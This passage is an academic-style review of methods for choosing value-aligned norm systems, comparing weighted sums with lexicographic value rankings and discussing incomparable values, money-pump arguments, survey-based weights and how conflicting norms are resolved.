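An authority that thinks in terms of weights but can't state them can still rule out some options. For two values with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0, let d₁ and d₂ be one system's advantage over another on each value. The difference between their total scores is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + w₂(d₁ + d₂).

If d₁ and d₁ + d₂ are both at least 0, the first system scores at least as high whatever the weights. "Admit everybody" passes this test against "deny the elderly", with d₁ = 1.8 and d₁ + d₂ = 0. It fails against "admit the young", with d₁ = 0.3 and d₁ + d₂ = −0.5, so the ranking doesn't settle that comparison. The authority then only has to decide whether the right to life is more than 2.67 times as important as austerity.

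### Weights from a survey

One way to avoid arbitrary weights is to take them from data. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, do this with a weighted sum, although three of them had argued against sums in 2020. As in the thesis, each value has judgement functions that score performing and skipping an action, and these give the degree π(v, n) to which norm n promotes value v. Each value also has a numerical relevance, r(v), and the score of a norm system Ω is

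va(Ω) = the sum of π(v, n) × r(v) over all norms n in Ω and all values v.

Serramia and colleagues say there is no universal way to set a value's relevance. They require only that equally important values have the same relevance and that more important values have more. The formula from the hospital example is one option.

Their case study uses the European Values Study, a survey that has asked people in many European countries about their values every nine years since 1981. The case study considers whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The two values are religion and permissiveness.

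The relevance of religion is the share of respondents who said that religion was important in their lives, and the relevance of permissiveness is the share who said that it wasn't. Each value's judgement of adoption is the average answer its group gave to a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. Its judgement of divorce is the group's average answer to a question about whether divorce can be justified. All answers are on a scale from −1 to 1.

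| Country | Relevance of religion | Relevance of permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The score for prohibiting an action is the negative of the score for permitting it, so the method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

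The case study shows that an authority can get all the necessary numbers from a survey, but it doesn't help decide between weight and priority, because in each country following only the more important value would lead to the same norms as summing over both. The two values conflict only over adoption in the Czech Republic, where the judgement is −0.09 for religion and 0.12 for permissiveness. The sum would favour prohibition only if the relevance of religion were above 0.57, whereas a lexicographic rule would favour it above 0.5, where religion becomes the more important value. The two rules would therefore give different results only if the relevance of religion were between 0.5 and 0.57, and it is actually 0.22.

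The values also have almost no effect on the result of this calculation. Multiplying each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adding these up gives the average answer of all respondents, apart from small differences when people skip a question. A country therefore permits adoption if its average answer to the question about homosexual parents is above the midpoint of the scale, and the same norms could have been found without asking about religion.

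Serramia and colleagues call their approach inherently utilitarian and accept the usual risks of utilitarianism, including that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They also point out that people in different countries can rank two values the same way but understand them differently. For example, religious respondents in Sweden were more favourable to both actions than non-religious respondents in Albania. Any rule that used only the ranking of values would miss this difference.

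### Judging norms by their outcomes

The weighted sums used to select norms add scores across both values and norms. The 2020 objection is mostly to adding across norms. Requiring a passport, a security check and a customs form counts as three times as much safety as requiring one of them, but it may not make a border three times as safe. A method could avoid this and still let values trade off against one another by scoring the state of society that the norms produce together.

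*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) models a value as preferences over states of the world. It measures how well a norm aligns with the value by how much those preferences increase as the world changes under the norm. The model can also combine the preferences of several agents or the preferences that belong to several values. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also assesses whether a norm leads to more preferred states, and compares two norms by subtracting one's degree of alignment from the other's. Montes and Sierra (2020) applied the model from *Value alignment* to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and used it to define versions of equilibrium and optimality for values.

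The tax model that Riad and colleagues adapted comes from this line of work. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give each value v a function f_v that scores every state from −1 to 1. The alignment of a norm system N with the value is the expected score of the final state when the society runs under those norms:

alignment(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)].

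They estimate this by simulating the society many times for a fixed number of steps. In the tax model, the agents start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of the 200 always try to evade tax. They run an evolutionary algorithm separately for each value to look for the settings with the highest alignment.

A state can score at most 1 for a value, so adding more norms for that value has a limited effect. Suppose the border example used this kind of score, with a weight of 2 for free movement, a weight of 1 for safety, and no demotion. If free crossing fully achieved free movement, it would score 2, while safety norms could score at most 1 in total, however many there were. This answers the border version of the 2020 objection without giving free movement absolute priority, since a large improvement in safety could still outweigh a small loss of free movement.

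Scoring outcomes also accounts for norms whose effects depend on one another. For example, a fine for tax evasion achieves nothing if the government never catches anyone, but adding up separate scores for each norm would give the fine the same score whether or not the government does. Montes and Sierra measure each norm's contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much a member adds to every possible coalition of the others. They also measure how well norms designed for one value serve other values.

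They combine equality and fairness by multiplying the two scores instead of adding them, which favours balanced scores. If both scores are negative, they negate the product so that the result is also negative. The average scores that Riad and colleagues give for Montes and Sierra's two settings yield a product of 0 for the setting that maximises equality and about 0.55 for the one that maximises fairness. A lexicographic rule that put equality first would choose the setting that maximises equality, even though it does not promote fairness.

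However, when only one score is negative, improving another value can lower the product. If fairness stays at −0.1 and equality rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the product falls from −0.01 to −0.09. With a weighted sum, an improvement in any value always raises the total.

Montes and Sierra criticise the methods of 2018 and 2020 for taking each norm's support for values as an input without justifying it. They argue that researchers should establish this support from the norms' effects. This requires a model of society good enough to simulate and a formula for each value, which is feasible for a simple tax system but much harder for the 1,411 articles that French citizens proposed.

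### When a small gain overrides a large loss

One objection to lexicographic rules is that a norm system wins if it does even slightly better on the most important value, however much worse it does on everything else. The garbage example from *Encoding Ethics* illustrates this with three norms, no two of which can be in force together, and a ranking that puts civility above timeliness.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
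|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may kick garbage out of their way | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all garbage they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The weighted sum selects the duty to clean up garbage in one's way. A lexicographic rule that used these degrees would select the duty to clean up all garbage in sight. This second duty scores 0.1 higher in civility but 0.5 lower in timeliness, so the weighted sum would also select it only if civility were more than five times as important as timeliness.

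Defenders of the graded method can reply that it compares labels rather than such fine degrees. If the authority labels both 0.4 and 0.5 as promotion, the two duties tie on civility. If it also labels −0.5 as demotion and −1 as high demotion, the lighter duty wins. A very small difference could still decide the outcome if the authority drew the line between two labels somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5.

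Labels are also safer than a rule that ignores small differences. Suppose a rule ignores differences in civility of up to 0.1 and then compares timeliness. Norm A scores 0.5 for civility and 0 for timeliness, norm B scores 0.4 and 0.3, and norm C scores 0.3 and 0.6. B beats A, and C beats B, because the differences in civility are too small to count. But A beats C, because their civility scores differ by 0.2. Each norm therefore loses to another, so none is best. Labels prevent this because they give each norm a fixed place on the scale.

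However, they only reduce the problem. A norm that weakly promotes the right to life and strongly demotes ten lesser values still ranks above n₀. The graded method treats it as beneficial and adds it whenever the constraints allow, and it would add a hundred such norms just as readily. Once a norm has passed the screen, anti-lex-cel uses only its rank and never totals the harm to lesser values.

The graded method gives strong effects priority over weak ones even within a single value. Suppose one norm strongly promotes the right to life but excludes 50 norms that are compatible with each other and each weakly promote that right. If no other value is involved, the method selects the single norm. The authority's ranking of values doesn't justify this choice, because both options serve the same value. Serramia Amoros defends the general approach by arguing that an authority should choose the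 best norms even if that means having fewer of them. This makes sense if the 50 norms are nearly useless, but not if together they would save more lives than the single norm.

Another reply is that the authority controls the ranking, so it can rank the right to life and austerity equally if it doesn't want the right to life to override every saving. But the graded method then cancels effects of the same strength on the two values one for one. The authority can choose only between equal importance and absolute priority, so it can't express the view that the right to life is three times as important as austerity.

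For some pairs of values, ranking one above the other can reasonably be read as giving it absolute priority. An authority may believe, for example, that no gain in tidiness justifies any loss of life. Ranking the right to life above austerity is a harder case, because money that a hospital saves on one patient can pay for another's treatment. The authority can test its view by asking whether it would accept a severe loss in the lower value for the smallest noticeable improvement in the higher one. If it wouldn't, it doesn't give the higher value absolute priority.

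The authority could also use both readings in one value system. It would group values that can compensate for one another, weight the values within each group, and rank the groups in strict order. A solver could then take the groups one at a time, as it can with classes of norms. The authority would need to set weights only within groups, and small gains would override large losses only between groups, where the authority has decided that they should.

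## What it means when two values are not ranked

An authority needs a ranking of its values before it can read that ranking as a set of priorities or a set of weights. It might leave two values unranked for any of three reasons. It may not yet know which one matters more. It may have compared them and found them equally important. Or it may know everything relevant and still think that neither matters more and that they aren't equal.

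### Why the reason matters

An authority that doesn't yet know which of two values matters more should try to find out by consulting people, gathering facts or thinking for longer. If it has to act before it knows, it can use probabilities. The more confident it is that free movement matters more than safety, for example, the more reason it has to permit free crossing. An indifferent authority should record a tie, which the ranking method accepts. An authority that couldn't rank the values even with full knowledge should leave them unranked and consider every undominated norm system, because more research won't help it and there is no unknown ranking for it to assign probabilities to.

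The 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues treats a gap in the ranking as a comparison the authority cannot assess, which suggests missing knowledge. However, its random scores don't represent anyone's confidence. In the three-value example, v2's chance of outscoring v1 stays at one in six even if the authority strongly suspects that v2 matters more.

In the seven-norm border example, a tie leaves only the six safety systems on the list, while a gap also leaves {n1}.

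If free crossing and safety are recorded as tied, safety wins only because more norms serve it, so the result depends on how the drafters divided up the norms. If the two values are left unranked, both remain options however the norms were divided. An authority that records a tie merely because it can't decide is therefore letting the result depend on the number of norms.

### The small-improvement test

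Philosophers have a test for distinguishing options that are equal from options that are not ranked. Ruth Chang illustrates it with desserts in *Hard Choices*. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. But you may find that it doesn't, which would mean that the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty.

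In general terms, the argument is:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, B could take A's place in step 2, and A⁺ would be better than B. Step 3 rules this out, so A and B are not equally good.

The improvement has to be in the quality being compared. Adding whipped cream makes a pie tastier, but adding a dollar doesn't, so the dollar can't be used to test whether two desserts are equally tasty.

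An authority can apply the test to border rules. Suppose it thinks that requiring a passport, {n3}, is neither better nor worse than free crossing, {n1}, and that adding a security check, which gives {n3, n4}, is better than {n3} alone. If free movement and safety are tied, the ranking method puts {n3, n4} above {n1} because it contains two norms rather than one. If the authority still doesn't prefer {n3, n4} to {n1}, it should not record the two values as tied.

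A third value can show that two values are not equal, much as a small improvement to one of two options can. In the three-value example, v1 ranks above v3. Suppose the authority has also judged that v2 is neither more nor less important than either of them. If v2 equalled v1, it would rank above v3, and if it equalled v3, it would rank below v1, so it can't equal either. This argument doesn't work if the authority is merely undecided about v2. Its value system would be written the same way, but v2 could still equal v1 or v3.

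The test therefore doesn't rule out ignorance, because the sorbet might be slightly better than both versions of the pie without your noticing. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, and on whether a week of severe pain is worse for you than a year of moderate headaches. For other questions, she argues that practical certainty is enough. You can carry on to work if you are fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a hot car.

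The reply about taste doesn't help much at the border. A regulatory authority ranks values for a society, and it can be wrong about what that society considers important. The stakes are also high, so by Chang's standard the authority needs more confidence than a diner does. A sensible authority would investigate first, and would conclude that there is no ranking only after new information stopped changing its mind.

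### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers disagree about what the test shows when it rules out a tie. Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to argue that some options have no ranking at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes an example from Raz in which a person has to choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

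Raz calls such options incommensurable. Chang uses that word only for things that have no common unit of measurement, and points out that people can often rank these. A slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement both add to someone's well-being, and the achievement clearly adds more, even though no common unit measures the two contributions. So the lack of a common unit for free movement and safety doesn't justify leaving them unranked, and the ranking method doesn't need such a unit.

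Raz also thinks that people can choose rationally between options they can't compare. If a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, wanting the pear makes it rational to choose the pear, even though the want was not a reason in the original comparison. Chang objects that if the want was relevant to the comparison, Raz counts it twice, and if it wasn't, using it changes the question. The same objection applies to an authority that can't rank free movement against safety and then lets people cross freely because that is cheap. But the authority has a fairly good answer if it announced beforehand that cost would matter only when the values didn't settle the choice.

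Chang argues that no choice between truly incomparable options can be rational, because once comparison has failed, being "not worse" doesn't count in an option's favour. This conflicts with Sen's view that a maximal option is good enough. Broome is closer to Sen. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he argues that choosing rationally doesn't require thinking one option better, and that the donkey that starved between two haystacks died because it was irrational.

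Chang accepts that people choose rationally in hard cases like Raz's, and concludes that the options in them must be comparable after all. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being on a par. The difference between options on a par is greater than zero, unlike the difference between equal options, but it favours neither. This can happen when the options are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall worth. Boot rejects the fourth relation and argues that the small-improvement test supports Raz.

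If free movement and safety are on a par, checking every completion with a lexicographic rule may keep too many options. A bowl of sorbet and a slice of pie can be on a par, but a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet because the difference in size is large enough. But the lexicographic rule keeps {n1} as an option even when the alternative is a thousand safety norms, because one completion ranks free movement above safety.

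A range of weights would fit parity better. Suppose the authority thinks free movement is worth between half as much and twice as much as safety, with no exact figure, and only promotion counts. Free crossing is then worth between 0.5 and 2, and a single safety norm is worth 1, so the two are unranked. But three safety norms are worth 3, so they outrank free crossing. The drawback is that the authority has to say where the range begins and ends.

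If two values are on a par, the authority can also create a ranking itself. As Broome explains Chang's view, a person facing a hard choice can commit to one side and so create a new reason for choosing it. An authority could commit to free movement and then rank it above safety when it considers later norms. That ranking would exist only because of the authority's decision, so the authority shouldn't present it as a preference it had all along.

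Broome thinks hard choices are cases of vagueness. His main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy, and staying is definitely better if it is very dangerous. Broome thinks "better" has no sharp boundary between these cases, just as "red" has none between red and orange.

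He analyses vague words by considering all the acceptable ways to make them precise, which he calls sharpenings. A claim is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening. This is very close to checking every completion of a value system. If each completion is one way to make "more important" precise, a norm system that is best under all of them is definitely best, and one that is best under only some of them is a borderline case. An authority could settle a borderline case by stipulation, much as a law sets an exact age of adulthood. Chang objects that if hard choices were just indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle them arbitrarily, and that this would not explain why they are hard.

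Broome once argued for vagueness from his collapsing principle. Suppose staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is unclear whether leaving is better than staying. The principle implies that leaving is then definitely better, so it rules out cases like this. If there were a range of journeys for which leaving was definitely neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equal, such cases would occur at its edges, so the principle rules out that range too.

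Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries to all others for holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland isn't large. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for Elson than France, but France isn't definitely better either, because it may not count as large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He also argues that leaving should compare better and better with staying as the journey gets safer. Vagueness explains this, since leaving comes out ahead under more and more sharpenings, whereas Raz's view seems to imply a range over which added safety doesn't change the comparison. Broome regards this argument as inconclusive too.

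Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, while Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions whether vagueness rules out incomparable values. The small-improvement test can't decide between these views because, as Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument*, it gives the same result whether two options are incomparable or "better than" is just vague.

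### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, deny that options can be incomparable. They argue that all comparative expressions follow one rule: if two things can be assessed for a quality at all, one of them has at least as much of it as the other. By this rule, free movement must be more important than safety, less important or equally important.

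One argument against incomparability starts from the principle that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. It follows that two incomparable things must both be good or both not be good, since otherwise one would be better. Now suppose a sorbet is incomparable both to a pie with cream and to the same pie without cream. Then all three desserts are good or none is, so the cream can't be what makes the pie good. That is odd, because a small improvement can surely make a dessert good when it wasn't before. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments based on this principle and maintains that values can be incomparable.

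Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, an authority may still be unable to produce a ranking. Their rule is about how values in fact compare, while a value system records what the authority has judged. The rule also allows "more important" to be vague. Each way of making the term precise could make one value at least as important as the other, but different ways could favour different values. The authority would then still have good reason to check every completion.

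Dorr and colleagues also warn about ambiguity. Asking whether a seminar is longer than Fifth Avenue sounds absurd because "long" refers to time for a seminar and distance for a street. "Important" can be ambiguous too. Safety may be more important in that losing it would do more harm, and free movement in that it affects more people every day. An authority that can't say which value is more important may be asking two questions at once.

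### Losing through a series of acceptable choices

Another argument against gaps is that they let an authority make itself worse off one step at a time, as it does if it replaces {a, c} with {b} and then {b} with {a}. The argument is called a money pump because a trader could use such a series of exchanges to take someone's money. At the border, it could work like this:

1. The authority permits free crossing.
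2. Someone proposes replacing free crossing with the safety norms. The authority considers them neither better nor worse, so it agrees.
3. Someone else proposes bringing back free crossing with a small toll. The authority thinks this is worse than free crossing without a toll but not worse than the safety norms, so it agrees again.
4. The authority now has free crossing with a toll, which is worse than what it started with.

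This is the small-improvement pattern in a sequence of choices. If free crossing and the safety norms were equally good, free crossing with a toll would be worse than the safety norms, so the authority would refuse the second proposal. Proponents of the argument conclude that a rational agent must either rank any two options or treat them as equally good.

The argument is weaker here than against circular preferences. In Broome's simple case, a person prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. The swaps from X to Y and from Y to Z each look like an improvement, so the person has a reason to make both and ends up with Z, which they like less than the X they started with. An authority with a gap in its ranking may accept either border proposal but has no reason to, and refusing either one would prevent the loss.

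A common reply is to adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down or given up, which would rule out the toll. This policy can't leave the authority stuck as long as it can always keep its current norms. A proposal that is better than the current norms can't be worse than anything given up earlier. If it were, the current norms would be worse than that earlier option too, and the policy would have ruled them out. If a proposal isn't better, the authority can keep its current norms.

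It is less clear whether reason requires this policy or merely allows it. In Broome's version of the student's story, the student first chooses to stay rather than take a fairly safe journey. The next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses a riskier journey over staying. Neither choice looks wrong, but he ends up with a worse journey than he could have had. Elson argues that the student ought not to take the risky journey after turning down the safe one. Broome disagrees, because what the student ought to do may change once the first choice can't be undone.

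Broome's explanation is that at least one of the two choices was wrong. If the safe journey was better than staying, the first choice was a mistake. If it wasn't, the riskier journey was worse than staying, and the second choice was a mistake. One or the other holds under every sharpening, although it may be indeterminate which. This explains what went wrong, but not what the student should do on the second day.

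An authority that enacts norms once from a complete list doesn't face this problem, but one that revises its norms does. If the norms it gave up are still available, it can go back to them, and the policy only requires it to keep a record. If they are no longer available, refusing a proposal won't bring them back, and the policy makes the authority's choice depend on a comparison that no longer matters.

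Random scores can cause the same loss if the authority draws new ones for each amendment. In the three-value example, the authority would replace {a, c} with {b} with probability 1/12, and then replace {b} with {a} with probability 5/6. It would therefore make both changes about 7% of the time and end up with a worse system than it started with. This could not happen if it kept the first set of scores, because {b} can't score higher than {a, c} but lower than {a}.

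### What people do when they can decline to rank

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tried the small-improvement test on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In their first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 compared careers at two similar law firms. Participants could answer that one career was better than the other, worse or neither. They then repeated the comparison with two extra holidays added to one career.

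Of the people comparing two law firms, 92 first answered "neither", and 85% of these chose one firm once it offered extra holidays. Of those comparing careers as a lawyer and an artist, 42 first answered "neither", and 79% of these gave the same answer after the holidays were added. So most people who answered "neither" about the law firms treated them as tied, but most who gave that answer about the careers did not.

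In the second study, 105 people compared going out with friends to doing sports, and 104 compared two fitness clubs. The results were similar but less clear-cut. A small incentive led 77% of those undecided between the clubs to choose one, while 60% of those undecided between friends and sports remained undecided. Messerli and Reuter argue that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because people know what it's like to see friends or play sports.

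The small-improvement argument also requires people to prefer the improved option to the original. Of the 33 people who answered "neither" twice about the careers, 20 preferred the legal career with extra holidays to the one without, which was not significantly more than chance. In the second study, the corresponding share was 71%, which was significantly more than chance. In the first study, then, only 20 of the 99 people who compared lawyer and artist gave all three answers the argument needs. More than half of the 99 had ranked the careers straight away.

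These three answers are consistent with the transitivity that a partial order requires, although Messerli and Reuter describe them as a failure of transitivity. The answers violate a stronger condition: if x is not better than y and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Every ranking meets this condition, but a partial order can violate it without being inconsistent.

A third study tested whether people found the options incomparable or only roughly comparable. Of 155 participants, 71 said that a career as a lawyer was neither better nor worse than one as an architect. Messerli and Reuter then asked how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, would persuade people to choose one of the careers, and how important holidays were to them. The average answer was about nine days. The researchers reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose only for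 the sake of the holidays, so those who valued holidays more would need fewer of them. The correlation between how much people valued holidays and how many they needed was close to zero (−0.07), and the researchers took this as evidence for rough comparability.

This isn't strong evidence. People who find the careers roughly comparable should also need fewer holidays if they value each one more, so both views predict a negative correlation. Participants also had to give a number, so they couldn't say that no number of holidays would be enough.

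The studies apply only partly to norm selection. A career serves many values at once, and someone who can rank those values may still be unable to rank two careers, because the ranking doesn't specify how much weight each value has. The results are therefore better evidence of gaps in how people rank norm systems than of gaps in how they rank values. The participants were also imagining their own lives, while an authority chooses norms for other people and usually has time to investigate.

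The answer "neither better nor worse" could mean a tie, a gap or uncertainty, and only the follow-up questions helped to tell these apart. An authority could reduce this ambiguity by treating "equally important", "no ranking even with full information" (a gap) and "not yet known" as separate answers. To check an answer of "equally important", it could take two norm systems it considers equally good, add one small, compatible norm to either, and compare them again. If it still had no preference, it should record a gap instead of a tie.

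## How each approach treats conflicts between norms

Leaving two values unranked matters only when norms conflict, because otherwise the authority can enact every norm that serves either value. Selection methods remove conflicts before the norms take effect. Other methods let conflicting norms take effect together, so agents have to work out what to do when they can't obey them all.

When an authority selects the norms, only the authority uses the value ordering, and agents can follow the norms without knowing which values those norms serve. If agents resolve conflicts themselves, each agent needs an ordering of norms or values that it can apply when a conflict arises.

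### Removing conflicts before enactment

Serramia and colleagues use the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 to prevent two mutually exclusive norms from both being selected, and the value ordering determines which one is chosen. This approach assumes that the authority knows every conflict in advance, and that each conflict is between two norms and holds in all circumstances.

Finding the conflicts can be a lot of work. The 1,411 French proposals, for example, form 994,755 pairs. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a semi-automatic tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from contracts and looks for potential conflicts, such as one norm permitting what another prohibits. Some conflicts can't be found in advance because the norms don't exist yet. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) deals with agents that receive a continuing stream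 of norms, which may contradict earlier ones.

Serramia Amoros derives conflicts between norms from conflicts between actions. If two actions can't be performed together, a norm that obliges or permits one excludes a norm that obliges or permits the other. Two norms also exclude each other if one prohibits an action and the other obliges or permits the same action, or a more general or more specific version of it.

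These rules classify too many norms as conflicting. In the garbage example, an agent can't both throw the garbage aside and take it to the bin, so the rules don't allow both to be permitted, even though an agent with both permissions would have a choice between them. The rules also stop an authority from prohibiting agents from throwing garbage aside while permitting it when nobody is near, although this is a rule with an exception. As Bench-Capon and Modgil note, lawyers resolve such cases by preferring the more specific rule. With the thesis's method, the authority would have to write the exception into the prohibition itself.

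Three norms can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen 2007) gives an example in which your mother asks you to buy cucumbers or spinach, your father wants no cucumbers and your sister wants no spinach. A list of exclusive pairs can't represent this conflict, but the integer program can, with the constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2. It already uses a similar constraint to stop the authority from enacting all the special cases of a general norm.

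Conflicts that arise only in some circumstances are harder to handle. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and ambulance crews have a duty to reach anyone who has a heart attack. These norms conflict only when someone has a heart attack in the park. If the authority records them as exclusive, it has to give up one permanently. If it doesn't, it can enact both, but the method doesn't help resolve the conflict when it occurs. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* avoids this problem by treating two norms as conflicting only where their contexts overlap. An authority could get a similar result by exempting emergencies from the ban, but it would have to foresee which emergencies matter.

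### Exclusive norms that serve the same value

In 2020, Serramia and colleagues also required that exclusive norms have no promoted values in common. If σ(n) is the set of values that norm n promotes, the condition is

σ(n) ∩ σ(n′) = ∅ whenever n and n′ are exclusive.

The border example meets this condition, because free crossing promotes only free movement and the norms it excludes promote only safety. But suppose the border authority considers two other norms during an epidemic. One requires travellers to cover their faces, which limits infection, and the other bans face coverings, which helps officers identify travellers. Nobody can obey both, and both can promote safety. To meet the condition, the authority would have to deny either that the norms conflict or that both promote safety.

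When two norms concern the same action, a defender of the condition could reply that they can't both promote safety. Covering the face either makes people safer overall or doesn't, so a duty to do it and a ban on it can't both make people safer. The numerical formula in the thesis has the same consequence, because it gives a prohibition the opposite degree from an obligation to perform the same action. The reply doesn't work for norms that concern different actions. For example, a rule to drive on the left and a rule to drive on the right are exclusive, but either makes the roads safer than having no rule.

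The authority could get around the condition by splitting safety into health and security. It would then have to rank health against security, and if it couldn't, the ranking would have a new gap. It could also record the two norms as substitutable, since the condition doesn't apply to substitutable norms and the program uses the same constraint for them. This suits the two driving rules, which serve the same purpose. It would misdescribe the face norms, because a bare face doesn't limit infection, but the program would still not select both.

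The calculation works without the condition. If both face norms promote only safety, they have the same weight, so the program can treat them as equally good alternatives. The version of the method in the thesis leaves out the condition.

The numerical method requires the relations between norms to have certain formal properties. Serramia Amoros also admits that these requirements didn't help to ensure that the relations were well defined, and that they restricted the types of relations the method could consider. One requirement is that exclusivity is intransitive. Read strictly, this means that if norm A excludes norm B and B excludes norm C, A can't exclude C. Rules to turn left, turn right and go straight on at the same junction would break this requirement, because each excludes the other two.

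### Priorities among norms in force

When conflicting norms are both in force, an agent needs a way to work out what it ought to do. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, doesn't provide one, because a conflict between two obligations makes everything obligatory. Logicians can avoid this by finding the largest sets of norms that the agent can obey together, then choosing between them using priorities among the norms.

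Suppose one officer is on duty at the border. A norm that serves safety requires the officer to go to the gate if the alarm sounds there. Another norm, which serves health, requires the officer to go to the hall if a traveller collapses there. Both things happen at once. If health ranks above safety and the norms inherit this ranking, the officer ought to go to the hall. If neither norm has priority, there are two possible verdicts:

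- **A dilemma.** The officer ought to go to the gate and also ought to go to the hall, so any choice breaks an obligation.
- **A duty to do one or the other.** The officer ought to go to either the gate or the hall. Both choices are acceptable, but staying at the desk is not.

The philosopher John Horty works out both approaches using default logic, which deals with rules that hold unless something overrides them. According to a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, one approach makes an action obligatory if at least one acceptable set of conclusions supports it, which allows moral conflicts. The other, sceptical approach accepts only what all the acceptable sets support.

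If one norm requires an action and the other prohibits it, a duty to follow one or the other gives no guidance, because every choice satisfies it. For example, a traveller subject to both face norms would have a duty to cover their face or leave it uncovered.

Hansen also accepts only what all the acceptable sets support, and finds these sets with a method by Brewka. The method checks every way to complete the priorities into a full ranking, as an authority can do with a value system. It goes down each ranking from the top and keeps every norm that the agent can obey along with those already kept.

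Gaps in the priorities don't always affect what you should do. In the shopping example, suppose your mother and sister both have priority over your father, but neither has priority over the other. Under both completions of this ranking, you should buy cucumbers and no spinach. Hansen's formulas give this result, although the accompanying explanation swaps the two vegetables.

Hansen's priorities specify only which norms come before which others, so they can't distinguish equal norms from incomparable ones. An authority that has worked out which of its values are equal and which are incomparable would lose that information by using these priorities.

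### One ranking with three verdicts

Even a strict total order doesn't always settle what to do, because there are different ways to apply it. Hansen gives an example with three requests, from the most important to the least:

1. Your mother says that if you drink, you mustn't drive.
2. Your best friend says that if you go to the party, you should do the driving.
3. An acquaintance says that if you go to the party, you should have a drink with them.

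You go to the party. Hansen thinks it is clear that you should drive and refuse the drink, but several existing procedures give a different answer. Your mother's request applies only if you drink, so a procedure that starts with the requests that already apply leaves hers out.

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) studies three procedures, called Greedy, Reduction and Optimization, and shows that each corresponds to a way of comparing arguments when the norms are totally ordered. In the party example, your friend's request supports an argument for driving. The acquaintance's request and your mother's together support an argument against it, since you should have a drink and therefore shouldn't drive.

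| Procedure | How it treats arguments | Verdict | Request you don't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | An argument is as strong as its least important norm | Drive and drink | Your mother's |
| Reduction | An argument is as strong as its last norm | Drink and don't drive | Your friend's |
| Optimization | It rejects any argument that uses a norm outside the best set you can obey | Drive and don't drink | The acquaintance's |

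Only Optimization gives Hansen's answer. It is also the closest to norm selection, because it chooses a set of norms that agents can obey together before working out what those norms require. An authority that leaves its agents to resolve conflicts must therefore specify a procedure as well as an ordering.

### When an agent may break a norm

Following a norm can work against the value it is meant to serve. A park may ban vehicles to keep visitors safe and put up bollards to enforce the ban. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards keep the ambulance out. Replacing the bollards with fines would let the ambulance in, but would still discourage the driver from entering. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to be able to break norms because of cases like this.

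The main example is the British rule to drive on the left, which serves progress and safety. A driver approaches a stationary obstacle and can still stop safely. Carrying on or slowing down would obey the rule but lead to a crash, so the sensible options are to stop, change lane or mount the pavement. The result can depend on what an oncoming driver does.

| Choice | No oncoming car | Oncoming car stops | Oncoming car keeps going |
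|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The driver makes no progress | The driver makes no progress | The driver makes no progress |
| Change lane | No value suffers | The other driver loses progress | Both drivers lose progress and safety |
| Mount the pavement | Pedestrians are at risk | Pedestrians are at risk | Pedestrians are at risk |

When there is no oncoming car, the driver should break the rule by changing lane. The same reasoning rules out breaking it by mounting the pavement, which would put pedestrians at risk for no benefit. Changing lane is at least as good for both progress and safety, so the driver doesn't need to rank one against the other, and a partial order, or no order at all, is enough.

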